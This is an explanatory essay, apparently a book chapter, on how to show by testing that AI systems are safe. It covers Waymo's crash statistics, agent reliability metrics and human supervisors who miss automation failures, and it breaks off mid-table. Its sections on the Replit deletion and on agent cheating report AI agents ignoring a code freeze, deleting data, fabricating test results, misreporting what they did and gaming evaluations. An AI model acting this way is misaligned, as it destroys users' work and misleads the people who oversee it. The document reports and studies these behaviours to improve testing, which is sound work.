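Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to show that an AI system is safe by using it. At the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to go. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The faultless distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars do no worse is

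ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components. That standard would reduce the distance to 64 million miles, but few people would want regulators to accept so little confidence when judging deaths.

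The calculation is optimistic because it assumes nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Meeting these distances would also show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If they are in fact 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. For cars that are 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

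Injuries are far more common. Police recorded 77 for every 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. The hundred cars could drive that far in two months.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving them before selling them. They recommended simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilot schemes, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

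### Waymo's deaths and injuries

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the calculation. The company runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

People have died in crashes involving those cars. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it when a speeding SUV hit the queue, killing one person and injuring five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

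Two deaths in 271.3 million miles give an upper confidence bound of 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The most likely rate is 0.7, which is below the national rate. So on deaths alone, Waymo's cars could be much safer or much more dangerous than the average driver.

Both deaths belong in the comparison, even though other drivers ran into the back of stationary or slower traffic. The national rate also includes deaths in crashes that the human driver did not cause, so blameless crashes can only be left out if they are removed from both rates. The national rate is a poor comparison in other ways too. It includes freeways, whereas Waymo's figures cover only surface streets. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a death in a collision between a Waymo and an ordinary car is counted against Waymo's miles alone.

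Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to show a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. Instead, it offers a simulation in which its software drove through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

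The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The percentage uncertainty in a count shrinks roughly with the square root of the count, so 180 crashes determine the rate to within about 15%. A count of two deaths, by comparison, is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.2 to 7.

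A low count can still be informative if the comparison group would have had a high one. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size. Deaths alone are too rare for this comparison. At the national rate, only about three would be expected over the whole distance, and even with no deaths, that distance would have been just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national one.

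Deaths may fall by more or less than injuries do, because a system can prevent some kinds of crash far better than others, and the kinds that injure people most often are not always the kinds that kill them. By Waymo's count, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind.

### The dispute over the human benchmark

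Counting Waymo's crashes is fairly easy because federal rules require the company to report them, but working out a comparable rate for human drivers is harder. Waymo took police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. Two adjustments then raised the human rate. A federal study estimated that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo increased the recorded number by nearly half. It also gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes.

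Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, and both favour Waymo. The reporting adjustment matters less than it might seem to, because without it the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities, and that it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

The best check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. The researchers left the police figures unchanged and removed from the driverless cars' figures the crashes they judged too minor to report to the police. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had not had expensive sensors and a famous company's name on it. They judged 78% too minor.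 They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Waymo's cars, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Waymo's cars, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
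| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The overall reductions are nearly the same, but they are based on very different human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the crowded city itself. A factor of three or more is still a lot to attribute to busier streets, and Waymo's 90% reduction depends on that factor.

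A deliberately harsh comparison gives a minimum estimate of Waymo's advantage. It compares every injury crash that Waymo reported in San Francisco, however slight, with the unadjusted police rate of 1.27, and Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. Waymo's cars therefore very likely have fewer injury crashes than the people driving around them, although the size of the advantage is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

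Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, the rate would have been 48% lower than that of human drivers.

Some of the advantage comes from Waymo's cars often being empty, with no one inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that counted had nobody in them. Waymo replies that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Airbags deploy whether or not the seat is occupied, so empty seats can't be the main explanation.

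Speed is harder to rule out as a reason for the difference in injuries. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also did far more of their driving on these roads, lower speeds would explain some of that difference. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

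Other critics, such as Streetsblog USA in *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), accept the numbers but object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want to know how it compares with a sober professional, but Waymo says there are no public data for making that comparison. The nearest substitute is an analysis by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Using recent models helps account for the better safety equipment in newer cars, but their drivers may be no more sober than average.

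When a city is deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, comparing them with the average driver sets too low a standard if they will mostly replace buses or careful cab drivers. The city also can't learn much from a comparison with human drivers about how much safer the taxis could become. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Better software in the taxis can prevent only some of those crashes.

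### When the arithmetic misleads

The rule of three works only if the trial is a fair sample of future use. Suppose the charity's chatbot handles every subject perfectly except heating, where it gets one email in ten wrong. In spring, 2% of emails are about heating, so it fails on only 0.2% of all emails and has a 55% chance of handling 299 emails without an error. In winter, 40% of emails are about heating, so its error rate rises to 4%, four times the 1% limit, even though the charity tested it properly. The charity could avoid this by testing each subject separately, with enough emails about each to support a limit.

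People who run trials also tend to pick easy cases, often with good intentions. A caseworker who is unsure of a new chatbot may give it the simple emails and keep the difficult ones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts made a similar point about Waymo, whose cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This is a problem only when somebody cites the record to support using the cars elsewhere, because on such roads the intended use matches the trial. For example, millions of miles driven in cities that rarely get snow provide no evidence of how the cars would drive in it.

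Failures that come in clusters make a trial smaller than it looks. If the charity tests 300 emails, but they come in batches of ten from tenants who all received the same letter from their landlord, the chatbot may get a whole batch right or wrong together. It has then passed 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Usually the overlap is only partial. Statisticians approximate the effective number of cases as

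n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the size of each batch and r measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With batches of ten and r at 0.2, the 300 emails are worth about 107, and the bound is 2.8%.

Clusters of failures are a particular concern with AI because every copy of a system shares the same flaws. A thousand cars running the same software might all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, which rarely happens with human drivers. Waymo's margins of error are based on the assumption that its crashes are independent. That is probably close enough for everyday collisions, which are scattered over five cities and several years. It would not hold for a fault that affected the whole fleet at once, and the mileage is little help in estimating how likely such a fault is. Most of Waymo's figures also combine different versions of the software,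 so the current version has driven fewer miles than the total.

People can also fool themselves by repeating a trial until the system passes. A chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 drafts without an error. If the charity runs up to ten such trials, making a small change after each failure that leaves the error rate the same, the chance of at least one clean run is 40%. Starting again after a repair is legitimate, since the repaired chatbot is a different system. But the charity should report every trial, and be much more sceptical of a pass on the tenth attempt than on the first.

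Finally, the count of failures includes only the ones people notice. If reviewers catch 60% of bad drafts, finding none in 299 drafts supports a failure rate below 1.7% rather than below 1%. People would almost certainly find out about a serious Waymo crash, but a tenant who loses part of a deposit because of bad advice may never realise the advice was wrong.

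## Testing AI agents for consistency and limited harm as well as accuracy

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself. If the housing charity replaced its chatbot with an agent, it might open a tenant's file, report a broken boiler to the landlord and book a follow-up call, all without a caseworker checking first. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a set of test tasks, which leaves out much of what the charity would need to know, including how consistently the agent performs and how much harm its mistakes could do.

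Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of cases. One fails on all repairs in shared buildings, which make up a tenth of the charity's cases, and gets everything else right. The charity can send those repairs to a caseworker and leave the rest to the agent. The other agent fails on a random tenth of cases, so a caseworker would have to check every case to find the failures.

Failures also differ in how much damage they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, describes two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

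### One success in eight attempts, or eight out of eight

If an agent has the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which AI researchers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is pᵏ, which they call pass^k.

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
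|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 99.2% |

For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent has to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

Pass@k is a fair measure when failed attempts do no harm and a successful one is easy to recognise. For example, a programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, run them all through a thorough set of tests and keep one that passes. Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt moves money.

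Running each task several times also shows whether an agent with 90% accuracy fails the same tasks every time or fails at random. The agent that can't handle shared buildings scores 90% on both pass@8 and pass^8, because it either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The agent that fails at random scores nearly 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8. With one run per task, the charity could not tell the two agents apart by their scores.

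### The Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries think about reliability, and came up with four qualities to test, measured by twelve metrics.

| Quality | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
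| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them |

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's results by running each task several times and calculating (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early draft, and the researchers corrected it in the version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026.

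An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little without the success rate. Five runs are also so few that an erratic agent can look more consistent than it is. If its results were coin tosses, it would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five tosses sometimes come out the same by luck.

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the requests scores 0.75. The score can miss some instability. If the new wording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed but also complete ten others it had failed, the score is still 1.

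For predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the failures. An agent with the same success rate that gives 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails is less well calibrated but far more useful, because people can check the work it rates low. The combined measure, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The first agent scores 0.79 and the second 0.97. Ratings given after a task come too late to prevent actions that can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person.

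To measure safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. A violation counts even if it does no harm. Suppose an airline's AI agent accepts a booking reference instead of checking the caller's identity, and changes the booking. The caller may well be the passenger, but somebody who guessed the reference could also have had the booking changed.

The researchers give each task with a violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and their average severity. An agent that does something mildly harmful in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that does something disastrous in 1%. The worst harm counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas in the airliner guidance the limit becomes 10,000 times stricter when severity rises two levels. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety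 out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average. A buyer should ask for the number of severe violations and read what happened in each one.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Every model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each request five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data.

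τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Leaving these out raised the models' accuracy. It also made their confidence look better calibrated, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Anyone who writes their own test should have a second person check the answers before blaming the agent.

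Over the two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and altered data formats well, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

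The models' confidence ratings became noticeably closer to their success rates. But on GAIA the models got no better at rating their successes above their failures, and some of the newest got worse. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

Some features of the method may make recent progress look smaller than it was. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling broken tools and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The researchers also turned off the setting that makes a model vary its word choices, but users can't change this setting in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models therefore ran with more randomness, which could have lowered their consistency. The formula also gives a model full marks for consistency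 if it fails the same task five times. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggested that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. A simpler explanation for part of this is that weak models fail the same tasks every time.

Other features could make the agents look better than they would be at work. The tests include no deliberate attacks, and 26 tasks are too few to measure rare harms well. An agent with no severe violations in 26 independent tasks could still commit them in up to 11% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. The researchers also used only one piece of software per benchmark to connect the models to their tools, and they acknowledge that other software might give different results. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Their developers have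 all released newer models since, so anyone choosing a model now would need fresh results.

### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

Rabanser and colleagues defend testing reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept the objection for an agent that never fails, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

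I think the objection is stronger about consistency than this reply suggests. An agent with an average success rate of 99.9% has at least a 99.2% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight on a typical task, however its failures are spread across tasks, so for many uses its accuracy would be enough to show that it is consistent. But accuracy doesn't measure how bad the failures are. At 200 tasks a day, that agent would still fail about once every five days, and a deleted database would count the same as a misnamed folder.

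Another objection is that consistency isn't always good. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can drop or reweight the metrics to suit the use. That is sensible, but it also lets a vendor pick weights that make its product look good, so a buyer should settle the weights before seeing any scores.

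The more an agent does alone, the higher its scores need to be. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. Relying on it as an assistant still requires a reviewer who reads the work before approving it.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts.

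Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's page for his company, *SaaStr*. The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results, and wrongly told him that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin seems to have believed this, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered databases. Replit recovered the data, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

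On a list of completed tasks, this would be one failure after nine days of work. To find out how likely such a failure is, a tester could put a copy of the database in a sandbox, a closed environment where damage doesn't matter. The tester would announce a freeze and then set a task in which wiping the data is a tempting shortcut, such as clearing an error that would disappear if the database were empty. After each of many runs, the tester would record:

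- whether the agent changed anything during the freeze
- how much data it destroyed
- how long it took to restore the data from a backup
- whether the agent's account of what it had done was true

The tester has to compare the database before and after each test run, because an agent that deletes data may also give a false report. The runs should give the agent the same permissions it will have in real use. An agent that ignores an instruction does much less damage if its account can't delete the live database. Removing that permission is usually easier than proving that the agent will never misuse it.

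Severe failures are too rare for testers to rely on seeing them in ordinary tasks. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents from Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that collects public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 79% of them as doing no real damage or causing only a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. But if the 3.4% is roughly right and an agent misbehaves in one task out of 20, it would do something severe about once in 590 tasks. A tester giving it ordinary work would then need nearly 1,800 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a severe failure.

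### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

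| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 figures are on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures are in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

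The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% matters a great deal when choosing a model to work unattended, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is only three runs in 1,000, which is too few to base a choice on. The developer's name is also a poor substitute for the model's own score, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so 8% could mean that a model always cheats in two of them and never in the rest, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. The first pattern would be much easier to manage if the buyer could identify those two scenarios. Everyday work may also offer fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios do.

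The rates depend heavily on the test. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a test in which an Astra model from OpenAI was told that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, the model used the program in none of five attempts. That change is too large to be luck, although five attempts can't show that the cheating had stopped altogether. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. But an employer would still want to know that a program had chosen the moves.

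Clearer instructions don't always stop models from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Detailed prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models.

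Cheating can also inflate the success rate. With the ordinary instructions, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read files containing the answers. Suppose one model passes 900 out of 1,000 tasks but cheats on 200 of those, while another passes 820 and cheats on 10. The model with the lower score has done 810 tasks properly, compared with 700 for the other. Its open failures are also less of a problem than the other model's 200 hidden ones, because people know that the openly failed tasks still need doing.

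Cheating is difficult to count. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for it in the records of its own tests, and warns that its figures are lower bounds because the model may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in ordinary programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes detection more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

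A company choosing a model could use Gray Swan's figures to rule out the worst ones. It could then test the remaining models several times on each of its own tasks, with the instructions and permissions they would have at work. Somebody should read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failures, because a run that passed by cheating looks the same in the totals as a legitimate pass.

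## Testing whether supervisors notice failures

Many organisations plan to deal with an AI system's mistakes by having a supervisor watch it and step in when it fails. The share of failures that supervisors notice in time is their detection rate, and it matters as much as the system's error rate. A system that is wrong once in 100 cases makes 10 errors in 1,000. If supervisors catch 90% of those errors, one gets through, but if they catch 30%, seven do. The organisation would then need a system that made a seventh as many errors to get back to one.

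Supervisors can miss many of a system's failures even when they are competent and know that it can fail. Psychologists have found this repeatedly in flight simulator experiments since the early 1990s.

### Missed failures in flight simulators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, while for the others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

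After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were noticing far fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So the failures were not too hard to see, and people missed them only when they had other work. The sessions lasted half an hour, so this doesn't show that someone with nothing else to do could keep watching all day.

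In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, steering with a joystick while responding to gauges and points on a map. For half of the students, an aid announced events and told them which button to press, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

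| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six unannounced events. Students with the aid noticed 59%, going by these averages, although the figure in Skitka's discussion is 65%. Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The aid would be worth having if every event mattered equally, but not if the events it missed were the dangerous ones.

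The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. Asking supervisors how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference, though this result is weaker than it looks because the second person also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, or putting the word "Verify" on the screen each time, made no measurable difference either. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions (2.59, compared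 with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Pilots can also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Skitka also mentions a parallel NASA experiment in which two-pilot crews showed the same bias, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

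### Why experienced people miss failures

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias mainly by where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, so they tend to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. The review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which makes sense if people practising with a reliable system mostly watch it work. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. This fits Skitka's training result, in which students who knew about the bias still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

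*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) looks more closely at how people come to accept bad advice. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants had followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked the readings that would have exposed it, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks.

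But some people did check and still went wrong. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a person may see a reading that contradicts the aid and discount it, or may look at the reading without taking it in. Eye tracking would not distinguish either case from careful supervision.

#### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A supervisor with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong, and will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Suppose a supervisor looks at a gauge for two seconds once every 20 seconds. If a fault shows on the gauge for ten seconds, the supervisor has only a 60% chance of seeing it, even if this schedule is the best way to divide their time. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the supervisor looks less often than they should.

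In Skitka's study, students with the aid noticed 59% of the events, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events, even though they also had to steer. The gauges in this study also returned to normal after ten seconds, so a sensible routine of this kind could in principle have produced the lower figure. But the students with the aid did not steer measurably better as a result of paying less attention to the gauges.

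The life-support experiments address Moray's objection more directly. In the version Manzey and colleagues used, each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses. The researchers can therefore compare the readings a participant opened with those needed to check the diagnosis, whether or not the aid was wrong.

Moray was right that a low detection rate is not enough to blame the supervisor, but the errors get through whether or not the supervisor is at fault. If a perfectly sensible supervisor would catch only 60% of failures, an organisation deciding whether to rely on the system should plan for that rate or change the job so that the supervisor has less to watch.

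### When the machine makes more of the decisions

Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of a task. People generally did better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over. The trade-off was much steeper in experiments where the less automated version interpreted information and the more automated version recommended or chose what to do.

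Manzey and colleagues describe one of these experiments, in which Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots whose aircraft was icing up. Some pilots had an aid that identified where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, and their performance fell further if it had recommended a response. The pilots could have felt from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong.

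Supervisors may miss errors even when people make the final decision. In an experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found complacency and automation bias at every level of automation they tested. Only the most automated aid made it harder for people to take over by hand.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with complex systems at work, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments used students, so caution is reasonable. An organisation can respond by testing its own supervisors and repeating the test whenever the system takes on more of the work. The housing charity's caseworkers might be good at spotting errors when the chatbot only looks up the relevant law, but much worse once it drafts the whole reply.

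### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The following timings come from the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

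| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected the woman, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up from the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer away |

The car had slowed only from 45 to 39 miles per hour by the time it hit her. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

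The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. Parasuraman and colleagues saw monitoring decline after 20 minutes, but the similar timing is weak evidence of the same effect here, because the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, though some people might call it misconduct. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way of dealing with complacency.

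A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking away. Before anyone was killed, Uber could have used such footage to measure how much its operators watched the road. The company had also switched to a single operator per car. Skitka's experiment suggests that a second person would not necessarily have watched the road any better, but a colleague in the next seat might well have objected to the phone.

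After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a formal system for managing safety. The agency closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had bought the test-car business, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but it requires constant supervision from ordinary customers rather than paid operators like Uber's. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and that 14 people died in those 211 crashes.

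For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
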